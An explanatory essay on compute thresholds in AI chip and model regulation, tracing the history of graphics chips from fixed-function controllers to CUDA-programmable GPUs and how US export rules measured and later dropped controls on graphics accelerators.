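# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and the precedent of programmable graphics chips

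## What compute thresholds measure, and the argument from graphics chips

A compute threshold is a figure in a law or export rule that determines which computer chips or AI models are subject to special requirements. For chips, it is based on how much calculation the chip can do, and for models, on how much calculation went into making them. A chip above the threshold may need an export licence. The developer of a model above the threshold may have to test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Regulators use compute thresholds because computing power is fairly easy to measure and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

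Compute thresholds are only as good as the measures they use, and computing hardware changes quickly. Export rules once graded graphics chips by how many three-dimensional line segments they could draw per second, but the chips later became general-purpose processors that people now use to train AI. It is unclear whether the thresholds now in force will also become outdated.

### Operations, bits and chips

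The computation used to train an AI model is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, a format that stores a number's digits separately from the position of its point. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, would take about 53,000 A100s running for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

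Most of the arithmetic in a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum, a step called a multiply-accumulate. An artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, which takes 1,000 multiply-accumulates. Manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately, so they would list this as 2,000 operations on a datasheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, wrote that convention into its rule on AI chips because exporters had complained that there were several ways to count operations.

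A chip's headline speed is calculated from the number of its arithmetic units and how fast they run. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company began using in its data centres in 2015, has 65,536 multiply-accumulate units running at 700 million cycles per second, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the chip's peak is about 92 trillion operations per second.

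That speed holds only for 8-bit numbers, and a chip's speed is little guide to what the chip is good for unless the bit length is also given. Bit length is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. 8 bits can distinguish 256 values, and 16 bits can distinguish 65,536. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. When both inputs have 16 bits, the TPU's grid runs at a quarter of its speed, which reduces 92 trillion operations per second to 23 trillion. The grid does no 64-bit floating-point operations, which scientific simulation has traditionally needed, so a measure that counted only those would rate the chip at zero.

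The TPU is an accelerator, a chip that does one family of calculations faster than a general processor. It ran Google's own neural networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the server processor and the graphics processing unit (GPU) that Google compared it with. GPUs are also accelerators, originally built for drawing images.

An accelerator chip may or may not be programmable. In a fixed-function chip, the circuits determine the operations, and a user can configure them but cannot replace them with new programs. Software could tell IBM's 8514/A graphics board of 1987 which line to draw and in what colour, but could not give it a new kind of task. A programmable chip runs instructions written after the chip was made. For the Texas Instruments TMS34010, a programmable graphics processor of the same period, a programmer could write a new drawing routine or one that had nothing to do with drawing.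 IBM's board offered similar speed for much less money, which is the usual reason for building fixed-function hardware.

Many chips lie somewhere between these two. The first TPU accepts about a dozen instructions, which makes it programmable by the definition above, but it relies almost entirely on five that read data, read weights, multiply matrices, apply the neuron's output function and write the results back. Google could run several quite different kinds of neural network on the chip, but running a web browser on it would have been impractical. Programmability is a matter of degree, so any claim that a class of chips is "becoming programmable" has to specify how programmable they are becoming.

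### Three kinds of threshold

Regulators use three kinds of rules. A hardware-class control covers a chip or computer because of the kind of device it is. For example, entry 4A004 of the US export control list covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" whatever their speed. A chip-performance threshold covers chips whose rated performance reaches a set figure. Entry 3A090 of the same list, for instance, covers chips with a total processing performance (peak speed multiplied by bit length) of 4,800 or more. A training-compute threshold covers AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. The current example is in the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

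A control by hardware class relies on a definition rather than a threshold. Entry 4A004 also covers "systolic array computers". Engineers call the TPU's grid of multipliers systolic because numbers pass through it from cell to cell in a regular wave. But the entry defines the term as a machine whose user can control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. The TPU's wiring does not allow that, so the chip seems to fall outside this category.

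Performance figures can also apply to groups of chips. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of combined total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That figure equals the combined performance of 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold.

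### When a threshold is meaningful

A threshold is meaningful if its measure passes four tests:

- Someone can calculate the measure for the device in question.
- The measure tracks the capability that concerns the regulator.
- It separates the target from ordinary goods.
- Nobody can lower the figure on paper while the capability stays.

Writers on AI regulation list similar properties. Heim and Koessler favour training compute because it correlates with risk, costs little to measure, is hard to circumvent and can be checked by outsiders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical and treats such properties as unverified assumptions, namely that developers can reliably measure or report training compute, that the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so.

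Until 2006 the United States and its partners rated computers for export by composite theoretical performance (CTP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why officials dropped it. CTP was difficult to calculate. It gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do in bulk for multimedia, and so overstated the scientific value of those processors by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to separate vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for national security, from ordinary machines built with those cheap processors.

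Improving a measure by one criterion often makes it worse by another. Before choosing a replacement for CTP, officials considered proposals ranging from a count of a computer's processors to formulas that included memory and the speed of internal connections. A count is easy but crude. The more complex formulas were expected to reflect real performance more closely, but every alternative either raised problems of definition or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data. The same difficulty arises with AI models. Heim and Koessler accept that evaluations of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk than training compute, but evaluations are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter.

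The American chip rule has a similar trade-off. Entry 3A090 exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which keeps many ordinary products out of the licensing system. But a seller can change its marketing without changing the chip, so the clause that helps separate ordinary products from the rule's targets may also make the rule easier to avoid.

Thresholds can fail through obsolescence or circumvention. A threshold becomes obsolete when its measure stops tracking what matters, whether or not anyone wants that to happen. CTP became obsolete because computer design changed, and officials did not blame manufacturers for gaming the formula. Training-compute thresholds face the same problem more gradually, since researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical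 progress, not circumvention.

Evasion means changing a product or a label to escape the measure. After the first American rule on AI chips, in October 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as essentially the same chips as the restricted models, with slower data connections and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit performance. Model developers also have ways to evade thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that training thresholds do not count inference, the running of a finished model. They estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on inference can usually cut training computation by a factor of about 100 and, within limits, get an equally capable model.

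Smuggling is a failure of enforcement rather than of the measure, because a smuggled chip still scores above the threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats smuggling as a sign of a good definition, since buyers turned from legal workarounds to illegal ones after the United States tightened its chip criteria in October 2023. Renting restricted chips in a third country does not change their scores either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop that practice. The rule covers a new kind of use but keeps the old measure.

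### The argument in premises

The argument from graphics chips has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Graphics chips became programmable and so escaped the measure that governed them.
2. AI accelerators are making the same change.
3. Present thresholds depend on the class of chip or on a measure tied to one function.
4. Regulators will not revise the thresholds in time.

Therefore people will evade the thresholds, or the thresholds will become obsolete.

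People have argued for and against the conclusion without mentioning graphics chips. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds might soon become obsolete, and Heim and Koessler, in a revised version of their paper, objected that her account lacked nuance. The graphics-chip precedent adds a mechanism, programmability, and a case in which it supposedly already had this effect. The conclusion predicts that thresholds will be evaded or become obsolete, and these two predictions need different evidence. Product specifications, sales material and the timing of new models are evidence about evasion, because they show whether chip makers design around a threshold. Obsolescence depends on how well a chip's score still matches what people can do with the chip.

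The premise about graphics chips contains three claims. The first is that the chips went from fixed functions to general programs, and product records and programming manuals can establish when and how that happened. The second is that the chips escaped the measure, which can be checked in the text of successive control lists. The third, expressed by the words "and so", is that the first change caused the second, which is harder to prove. A chip might leave a control because it has become programmable, because ordinary products have become so fast that officials raise the threshold, or because officials decide that the category no longer matters. Only a comparison of the dates and the officials' stated reasons can show which reason applied.

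Whether AI accelerators are making the same change depends on which instructions successive generations accept, what software besides neural networks people run on them, and how much of the silicon designers devote to a single job. The direction of change matters as much as its size, because the analogy requires AI chips to start out narrow and then broaden. Most frontier AI work now runs on specialised hardware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this may not last. If developers learned to pool consumer gaming GPUs for a training run, the category of "AI chip" would become much harder to police.

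Checking the premise about present thresholds starts with reading the rules. Entry 3A090 names GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, vision processors and several other types of chip, and it matters a great deal whether this list limits the rule or only illustrates it. Anyone can then apply the formula to a programmable chip, a fixed-function chip and a chip that computes with analog signals, and see whether the score depends on capability or design. Training-compute thresholds need a separate check because they count the operations used to train a model and do not rate a device.

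The last premise is about speed. CTP stayed in use for more than a decade, while American officials rewrote their first AI chip rule after one year. In Europe, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, which does not require a new law, though it may not do so promptly. The obvious standard for "in time" is how long a chip maker takes to bring out a new design. Google designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, and modifying an existing chip should take less time.

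## How graphics chips went from fixed functions to general programs

Graphics chips became programmable twice. Texas Instruments released a fully programmable graphics processor in 1986, but cheaper fixed-function chips took over the mass market for PCs in the early 1990s. Programmability returned in 2001 and expanded until programmers could run ordinary C code on a gaming card in 2007. The argument from graphics chips requires a date for the change, but there are several possible dates, depending on how much freedom users must have before a chip counts as programmable.

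### Controllers with built-in drawing commands

NEC's µPD7220, one of the first widely used graphics chips, handled only part of the work of drawing a picture. *A Single-Chip Graphics Display Controller for Sophisticated Display Terminals* (Wise and Szejnwald, 1981) divides that work into six activities. The first three are keeping a description of the objects, reducing it to simple figures (for instance by rotating an object and removing its hidden lines) and calculating the parameters for drawing each figure. NEC left these to the computer's main processor because they differ from one application to the next. The other three are finding the memory address of every pixel, changing the memory at those addresses and continuously scanning the memory out to the screen. NEC built these into the chip's circuits because they are repetitive and the same for every application.

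NEC's µPD7220 went on sale in 1982. On command, it drew a line, an arc, a circle, a rectangle or a small character at 800 nanoseconds per pixel, or 1.25 million pixels per second. According to NEC's *µPD72220 GDC Design Manual*, one command sequence with five parameters draws all four sides of a rectangle if the rectangle is upright or turned by 45 degrees. For a rectangle at 30 degrees, the main processor would have to calculate the corners and send commands for four separate lines. The µPD7220 contained a program of 128 instructions that controlled how it handled commands, but NEC set these in read-only memory at the factory, and users could not replace them.

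Before NEC's µPD7220 chip, each graphics device came with its own library of drawing commands, according to Electronic Design's *NEC µPD7220 Graphics Display Controller* (2019). NEC's simple set of commands was easy to build into software, and the chip spread quickly through computer terminals. Intel released a clone in June 1983.

Hitachi's HD63484, introduced in 1984, took over more of the main processor's work. Hitachi's *HD63484 ACRTC Advanced CRT Controller User's Manual* (1985) lists 38 commands, 23 of them for drawing, including polygons, ellipses and the filling of enclosed areas. The chip accepted positions as x and y coordinates, converted them to memory addresses and drew up to 2 million pixels per second. Users could load a pattern for it to draw with and choose among eight conditions for drawing a pixel. They could not add new commands, because the chip's three internal processors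 ran Hitachi's built-in code and the computer only sent them commands and parameters. To draw a curve that was not on the list, a programmer had to calculate it on the main processor and send it as a series of short lines.

This was enough for a large share of the market. In *GPU History* (2018), the graphics market analyst Jon Peddie counts 88 add-in graphics boards for PCs in 1986 and 194 in 1988. Of these, 22% used the Hitachi chip in 1986 and 24% in 1988, so the number of boards with the chip grew from about 19 to about 47. By 1988, a programmable rival was overtaking the Hitachi chip.

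### The TMS34010

That rival was the TMS34010, which Texas Instruments' *TMS34010 User's Guide* (1988) describes as a "fully programmable 32-bit general-purpose processor". Its instructions covered the arithmetic, logic, data movement, conditional jumps and subroutine calls that any general processor needs. The fastest version took 132 nanoseconds per instruction cycle, or about 7.6 million cycles per second. Texas Instruments supplied a C compiler and a debugger, as it would have for an ordinary microprocessor.

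The designers added graphics instructions to these, including ones for drawing lines, filling an area and checking whether a point lay inside a window. The most useful was the pixel block transfer, which combines one rectangle of pixels, such as the image of a letter, with another, such as part of a page. The programmer chose the rule for combining them from 16 Boolean and 6 arithmetic options. There are 16 Boolean rules because two bits have four possible combinations and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, which gives 2^4 possibilities.

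The Hitachi chip had a built-in command for drawing ellipses, while on the TMS34010 a programmer wrote the routine and could change it later. *Famous Graphics Chips* (Peddie, 2019) recounts that the TMS34010's designers used an ellipse routine as a model when they planned the chip, and gave it 30 general registers so that such a routine could keep all its working numbers inside the processor. One early user told EE Times (1986) that his programmers could now "freely write software" where silicon had constrained them before.

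The memory interface mattered as much as the instructions. The TMS34010 had its own memory, separate from the PC's, which held the program, its data and the picture on the screen. It could address single bits, so pixels of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits could be stored without gaps, and the hardware aligned them. It also worked with video RAM, then a new type of memory chip. Peterson, Killebrew and colleagues (1988), who designed the chip's successor, explained in *BYTE* magazine that refreshing the screen from ordinary memory used up most of the available bandwidth. Video RAM copies a whole row of data into a separate register that feeds the screen, which leaves the processor free to use the rest of the memory. The PC's main processor could write to the graphics board's memory, halt the TMS34010 and restart it at a chosen address. PCs still use their graphics chips in much the same way, by loading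 a program and data into the card's memory and starting the program.

Texas Instruments listed many uses that had little to do with screens, including laser printers, robots, motor control, navigation and telephone exchanges. Compressing a fax usually took extra hardware, but Peterson and colleagues called it "just another program" for this family of chips. A patent by Guttag, McDonough and Maggi describes a processor of the same type working either beside a main processor or as the only processor in a small computer. According to Peddie, Texas Instruments had planned for the TMS34010 to run an operating system such as DOS by itself.

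The TMS34010's arithmetic instructions, however, handled only integers, so floating-point calculations had to go through slower software routines. In 1988, Texas Instruments added floating-point hardware in a separate coprocessor, the TMS34082, which connected to the successor chip and ran at up to 40 million FLOP/s. A chip can therefore be very general and still be poor at the arithmetic that scientific computing and performance thresholds depend on.

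### Why PCs went back to fixed functions

In November 1989 *BYTE* called the TMS34010 probably the most popular graphics processor in the PC market. Karl Guttag, the chip's architect, quotes this assessment (Guttag, in *Jon Peddie Article*) and adds that the chip's family dominated graphics cards for computer-aided design (CAD). Within a few years, fixed-function chips had taken over the mass market because of software and price.

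Microsoft had designed Windows to draw on the main processor and send the graphics board mostly low-level commands. Guttag estimated that a TMS34010 running Windows spent 90% to 95% of its time waiting for the main processor. Microsoft complained that the chip did worse on 20 basic graphics functions than IBM's 8514/A, which the OS/2 Museum's *The 8514/A Graphics Accelerator* calls the first fixed-function graphics accelerator for PCs. According to Peddie, Microsoft later traced the problem to the way the PC managed fonts in memory. So the slowness was partly due to software, but buyers had to use that software. To get the full benefit of the chip, programs had to use Texas Instruments' own interface, and few did. Most used IBM's VGA standard or its extensions, so several board makers added a VGA chip next to the TMS34010, which meant paying for two graphics chips.

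Texas Instruments cut its prices in early 1990, though Electronics (1990) quoted a sceptic who thought that high-resolution boards and monitors still cost too much for a large market. S3, a Californian start-up, then launched the 86C911. Tech Monitor reported at the launch that S3 had hard-wired the chip to perform a limited set of functions "quickly and inexpensively". These were the operations that Windows used most, such as moving windows, filling areas and drawing text. Cards with the S3 chip sold for as little as $499, according to TechSpot, while Number Nine's GXi, built around the TMS34010's successor, cost $2,495 when it came out in October 1991. The GXi was partly for CAD users and supported higher resolutions, so programmability explains only part of the price difference. Still, the S3 card was fast at what most buyers wanted. DOS Days, a PC history site, says that it and a rival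 fixed-function card ran at 5 to 10 times the speed of the fastest ordinary cards of 1991, and counts at least ten new accelerator chips in 1992.

By mid-1993 the fixed-function chips had become almost interchangeable. *Graphics Introductions Accelerate* (1993), an article in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, found that all the new ones supported the same features, including all 256 Windows raster operations. Each operation combines three bits, one each from the source, the destination and a pattern, so there are 2^8 possible rules. A TMS34010 could produce the same results by chaining several two-input transfers. The article also judged that such features affected speed much less than memory bandwidth did. If every program uses the same operations and memory bandwidth limits speed, most buyers gain little from being able to write new operations. Programmable chips remained in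 use in arcade machines, high-end PCs and scientific instruments, where the work varied more.

### The wheel of reincarnation

*On the Design of Display Processors*, published by T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland in 1968, describes a similar cycle in the 1960s. Early displays plotted single points, which the main processor had to keep replotting or the screen went dark. Designers therefore let the display hardware read a list of points from memory by itself. They then let it jump from one list to another, and later call a list as a subroutine, so that the letter A, for example, had to be stored only once. Drawing lines required arithmetic and conditions. By then the display hardware had become a computer, and it was so busy that its designers wanted a simpler device to take over refreshing the screen.

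In the passage that Crawshaw (2015) reproduces, Myer and Sutherland admit that they added a second processor, which also began to grow more complex. They named this process the "wheel of reincarnation". The Jargon File entry that popularised the term among programmers ends the cycle differently. In that version, someone notices that supporting two unlike processors is inefficient and moves the work back to the main one.

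PCs of the early 1990s followed neither version exactly. A simpler chip replaced the programmable graphics processor, while the general part of the work stayed on the main processor. Graphics hardware still lost generality, only a few years after gaining it. The wheel is a pattern that engineers noticed in their own projects, and it does not predict when the next turn will come. It is evidence against treating the history of graphics chips as steady progress towards general computing, and an analogy built on that history would allow AI chips to become narrower as well as broader.

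### From the fixed 3-D pipeline to shaders

Three-dimensional games prompted the next change in graphics hardware. To draw a 3-D scene, which is made of triangles, a computer finds where each triangle's corners fall on the screen, calculates how brightly they are lit, determines which pixels the triangle covers and colours those pixels. The first 3-D cards for PCs handled the pixel steps in a fixed sequence, which TechSpot describes as a "very rigid processing path". The main processor still did the first two steps, known as transform and lighting.

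Transforming a corner, or vertex, means multiplying its four-number position by a 4 × 4 matrix, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, nearly all of them multiply-accumulates. The British company 3Dlabs moved this work to a separate workstation chip in 1997. Nvidia's GeForce 256 brought it to consumers in October 1999 on a single chip with 17 million transistors. Using a single chip lowered the cost and raised performance, according to *Famous Graphics Chips* (Peddie, 2021). A programmer could supply the matrix and set the position and colour of the lights, but the lighting formula was built into the circuits. A game that needed a different formula, such as one for cartoon-style shading, had to calculate it on the main processor.

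Nvidia had many competitors. Peddie (2023), in *Famous Graphics Chips*, counts 47 companies that were designing or selling PC graphics chips in 1998. Each new visual effect required another mode in the hardware, and game developers wanted effects that nobody had built in. With the GeForce 3 in 2001, Nvidia let developers write the vertex step themselves, as a short program called a vertex shader. The University of Toronto's *Graphics Hardware* lecture notes date both vertex and pixel shaders to that year.

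Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton, who worked on the GeForce 3, described its design in *A User-Programmable Vertex Engine* (2001). A vertex program could have up to 128 instructions, chosen from a set of 17 that included multiplication, addition and the multiply-and-add of four-number vectors. It used 32-bit floating-point numbers and could not loop or branch. It took in one vertex and put out one vertex, and could not pass results to the next. These limits let the chip process many vertices at once without checking whether one depended on another. The GeForce 3 could do far fewer kinds of work than the TMS34010 of 15 years earlier, but it was much faster at the work it could do.

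Pixel programs were at first more restricted than vertex programs. They were only a few instructions long and used low-precision numbers in a narrow range, which was enough for mixing colours but not for most science. In 2002 ATI's Radeon 9700 introduced pixel programs with 24-bit floating-point numbers, and Nvidia followed with 32-bit ones in the GeForce FX. Researchers could now use the pixel units for scientific calculation. These contained most of a chip's arithmetic units, because a screen has far more pixels than a scene has vertices.

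### Computing with graphics commands

Some researchers had started before the better arithmetic arrived. In 2002 Mark Harris, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, and his colleagues simulated boiling, convection and chemical reactions on graphics chips by storing the state of the simulation as an image and drawing the next state from it. Harris also coined the name GPGPU, for general-purpose computation on GPUs. The same year, *Ray Tracing on Programmable Graphics Hardware*, by Purcell, Buck, Mark and Hanrahan, described how to trace rays of light through a scene with pixel programs. Ray tracing is a drawing task, but the pipeline's designers had not planned for it. Suitable chips were only just appearing, so Purcell and his colleagues evaluated the design largely by simulation.

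All such work required the programmer to express a calculation as a drawing. For example, to multiply matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the programmer stored each as a 2 × 2 image, with the numbers in place of colours. The programmer then had the chip draw a 2 × 2 rectangle in an off-screen part of memory. For each pixel of the rectangle, the chip ran a pixel program that read one row of A and one column of B, multiplied their entries in pairs and returned the sum as the pixel's colour. The top left pixel received 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The finished image was the product of A and B, which the main processor read back as numbers.

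Multiplying matrices by drawing pixels became cumbersome as the matrices grew. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices means drawing 1,048,576 pixels, each the sum of 1,024 products, or about 2.1 billion operations in total. Early pixel programs were too short to add up 1,024 products. If a program handled eight at a time, the programmer had to draw the rectangle 128 times and feed each picture into the next pass. A pixel program could also write only to its own pixel, and it could not share the numbers it fetched with the programs for neighbouring pixels. Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan found in 2004 that even nearly optimal versions were less efficient than good code on an ordinary processor, because the graphics chips could not fetch data fast enough to keep their arithmetic units busy.

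In 2004, Brook, a programming language from Stanford University, let programmers use graphics chips for general calculations without writing them as drawing commands. They wrote functions in an extended form of C and applied them to long streams of data. The compiler turned the functions into pixel programs and the streams into images. On five test applications, Buck and colleagues reported speeds of up to seven times those of an ordinary processor. The chip still did the calculations by drawing rectangles, and its restrictions on memory still applied.

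### CUDA

Nvidia's GeForce 8800, released in November 2006, removed the restrictions themselves. Earlier chips had separate processors for vertices and for pixels, so one group could sit idle while the other was overloaded. The top GeForce 8800 model had 128 identical processors that could run either kind of program, as well as programs of other kinds. Nvidia announced its CUDA software platform with the chip and released it in full in 2007. CUDA let programmers write for these processors in C with a few additions. Ian Buck, Brook's lead author, had joined Nvidia and led CUDA's development.

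In CUDA the whole matrix multiplication fits in one short function:

```
__global__ void multiply(float *A, float *B, float *C, int n) {
    int row = blockIdx.y * blockDim.y + threadIdx.y;
    int col = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    float sum = 0;
    for (int k = 0; k < n; k++)
        sum += A[row * n + k] * B[k * n + col];
    C[row * n + col] = sum;
}
```

The chip runs one copy of this function, called a thread, for each element of the result. The first two lines inside the function identify the element's row and column. The loop then performs all the multiply-accumulates, even if there are 1,024, and the last line writes the sum to memory. The code contains no images, rectangles or colours, and a thread may write to any address in the card's memory that the program has set aside.

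CUDA also addressed the problem that Fatahalian and colleagues had identified. In the function above, each thread fetches a full row and a full column for itself, so the threads together read about 2.1 billion numbers from memory. The GeForce 8800 had small on-chip memories that let groups of threads share data, which had been impossible when every thread had to be treated as a pixel. If 256 threads work on a 16 × 16 block of the result and share what they fetch, the number of reads falls by a factor of 16, to about 134 million.

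At this point graphics chips became general-purpose processors in the sense relevant to the argument. They still depended on a main processor to start their programs, and they were fast only when thousands of threads could do similar work side by side. Neural networks suited them well, since running or training one consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported in 2009 that a graphics chip trained one type of network up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor, which cut the training time for a model with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, and the network won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

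## How export rules measured graphics chips from the 1990s to 2022

Until 2003, American officials controlled exports of fast graphics chips by drawing speed. They rated computers separately, by arithmetic speed, and a graphics chip could count towards a computer's rating if it did the right kind of arithmetic. Officials dropped the national-security control based on drawing speed four years before programmers could run ordinary C code on a gaming card. The control lists therefore do not support the argument's first premise, that graphics chips escaped the measure governing them by becoming programmable. The arithmetic measure later left out most of what the programmable chips could do for AI, because it excluded calculations with low-precision numbers, which the chips did fastest.

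### Measuring a chip by the lines it draws

In computer graphics, a vector is a straight line segment. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list of October 2001, defines the two-dimensional vector rate as the number of ten-pixel vectors a device can draw per second. The vectors form connected chains and point in random directions, and the device must test whether each one lies inside the visible window. The manufacturer uses whole-number or floating-point coordinates, whichever gives the higher rate. The three-dimensional vector rate is measured the same way, with a third coordinate for depth.

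The definition fixes the length of the line segments and randomises their direction to make the figure harder to inflate. Otherwise, very short segments would raise the count without much drawing, and so would horizontal lines, which are easier to draw than slanted ones. The figure still measures only line drawing. It does not show how fast a chip multiplies numbers, how precise those numbers are or whether users can program it.

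The chips of the 1980s would have scored low. NEC's µPD7220 took 800 nanoseconds to draw each pixel, so it could draw at most 125,000 two-dimensional vectors per second, each ten pixels long. Hitachi's HD63484, which drew 2 million pixels per second, could have reached 200,000. A chip that draws 3 million three-dimensional vectors per second can redraw a wire-frame model of 100,000 lines 30 times a second, which is enough for smooth movement. That speed is useful in flight simulators and computer-aided design, including weapons design.

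### The control threshold and the licence exception

Entry 4A003 of the US list covered digital computers and related equipment, including graphics accelerators and graphics coprocessors in paragraph d. In March 1999, paragraph d applied to devices with a three-dimensional vector rate above 3,000,000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (1999). The Bureau became the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.

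Exporters could ship some controlled chips without a licence. One licence exception, GBS, let them ship graphics accelerators of any speed to a large group of countries of little concern. Another, CIV, covered chips below 10 million vectors per second sold to civil buyers for civil purposes in a group of countries that included China and Russia. An exporter could therefore sell a chip rated at 5 million to a Chinese film studio without a licence, but not to the Chinese army. A chip rated at 20 million required a licence for either buyer.

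The Bureau changed the level of the CIV exception separately from the control threshold and more often, so the two are easy to confuse. In November 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Expansion of License Exception CIV Eligibility for "Microprocessors" Controlled by ECCN 3A001* (1999) raised the exception from 10 million to 75 million vectors per second. Seven months later a second rule with the same title (2000) raised it to 100 million. Neither rule announced a change to the control threshold. The increases made it easier to sell fast chips to civil buyers in China and Russia, but not to military buyers.

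*Category 4* shows that the control threshold was 200 million by October 2001. It probably changed that April, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2001) revised the control on graphics accelerators. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agrees on common lists of goods with both civil and military uses, and its members had approved the revision on 1 December 2000. The 2001 list also left graphics accelerators out of the CIV exception. That exception had covered chips only up to 100 million, so it was no longer needed once the control exempted every chip up to 200 million.

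The graphics threshold rose from 3 million to 200 million, a factor of 67, in at most two and a half years. The threshold for whole computers in the same entry rose by a factor of just over three in that time. Officials were therefore giving up control of graphics hardware much faster than control of general computing.

The rules gave only general reasons for these increases. The 1999 rule on the exception cited technological changes, and the 2001 rule cited "rapid technological advances and controllability factors". The June 2000 rule helps explain "controllability factors". It announced a review of the level at which computers were "no longer controllable" because companies made and sold them so widely. In this sense, a product is controllable if governments can still keep it from a buyer who wants it.

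By then, consumer hardware had reached the old limits. When Nvidia launched the GeForce 256 for home computers in October 1999, it defined a GPU as a single-chip processor that could handle at least 10 million polygons per second. That speed was in the range where an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civil buyer in China, although the comparison is rough because polygons and ten-pixel lines are different tests. The Bureau raised the exception the following month, but its rule does not mention any product, so the timing does not prove that the GeForce was the reason.

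### The end of entry 4A003.d

On 5 March 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed paragraph 4A003.d, the entry on graphics accelerators, from the list. Its *Implementation of the 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2003) presents the removal as one of many changes needed to match the Wassenaar list, which the member states had revised in February 2002 and finalised that May. The Bureau gave no other reason for the removal, though it explained some of the other changes in the same document. For example, it reworded two controls on chip-making equipment so that they would depend on what the equipment could do and not on its design features.

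The order of events shows how much programmability the chips had at each step.

| Date | Export rules | Graphics chips |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Control threshold at 3 million vectors per second, CIV exception up to 10 million | |
| October 1999 | | GeForce 256, with fixed transform and lighting |
| November 1999 | CIV exception rises to 75 million | |
| June 2000 | CIV exception rises to 100 million | |
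| December 2000 | Wassenaar states agree to revise the graphics control | |
| Early 2001 | United States revises the control in April; the threshold is 200 million by October | GeForce 3, with short vertex programs |
| February 2002 | Wassenaar states agree the changes that end the control | |
| Summer 2002 | | Radeon 9700, with floating-point pixel programs |
| March 2003 | United States removes 4A003.d | |
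| November 2006 | | GeForce 8800, the first chip for CUDA |

The Wassenaar states agreed to loosen the control before the GeForce 3 went on sale. When they agreed to end it, consumer chips could still run only short vertex programs and low-precision pixel programs, and few people outside computer graphics knew of the first attempts to use them for science. Some official may have foreseen where programmable shaders would lead, but that would have been a reason to keep the chips on the list rather than remove them.

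Programmability would not have exempted a chip from the entry in any case, because paragraph d applied to graphics accelerators and coprocessors regardless of how they worked. A programmable chip such as the TMS34010 counted as a graphics processor, just as a fixed-function one did. Programmability also did not lower a chip's score. The programmable GeForce 8800 draws lines much faster than the GeForce 256. Had the 200 million limit stayed in force, later gaming cards would eventually have exceeded it. The only plausible exception would have been a card sold purely for calculation, such as the Tesla boards without display outputs that Nvidia introduced in 2007, because its seller might have argued that it was no longer a graphics accelerator.

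### The control that remained until 2008

The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that everything the 2003 rule released from national-security controls, including graphics accelerators, stayed under anti-terrorism controls. These restrict exports to a few countries whose governments the United States accuses of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and Syria, which did not include China or Russia.

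In the 2001 list, paragraph 4A994.g covered graphics accelerators that could draw more than 400,000 three-dimensional vectors per second, or more than 600,000 two-dimensional vectors per second if they could draw only in two dimensions. Workstations designed for and limited to printing and publishing were exempt. The three-dimensional limit was one five-hundredth of the limit in 4A003.d, so 4A994.g covered practically every 3-D card on the market.

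*Category 4* of the September 2008 control list still gave the figure as 400,000. By then Nvidia had been selling CUDA-capable cards for almost two years. Officials had quickly raised the stricter limit and then abolished it, but had left the weaker one unchanged for at least seven years. A threshold that covers every product in its class is out of date as a measure, but it still works as a ban on selling that class to particular countries.

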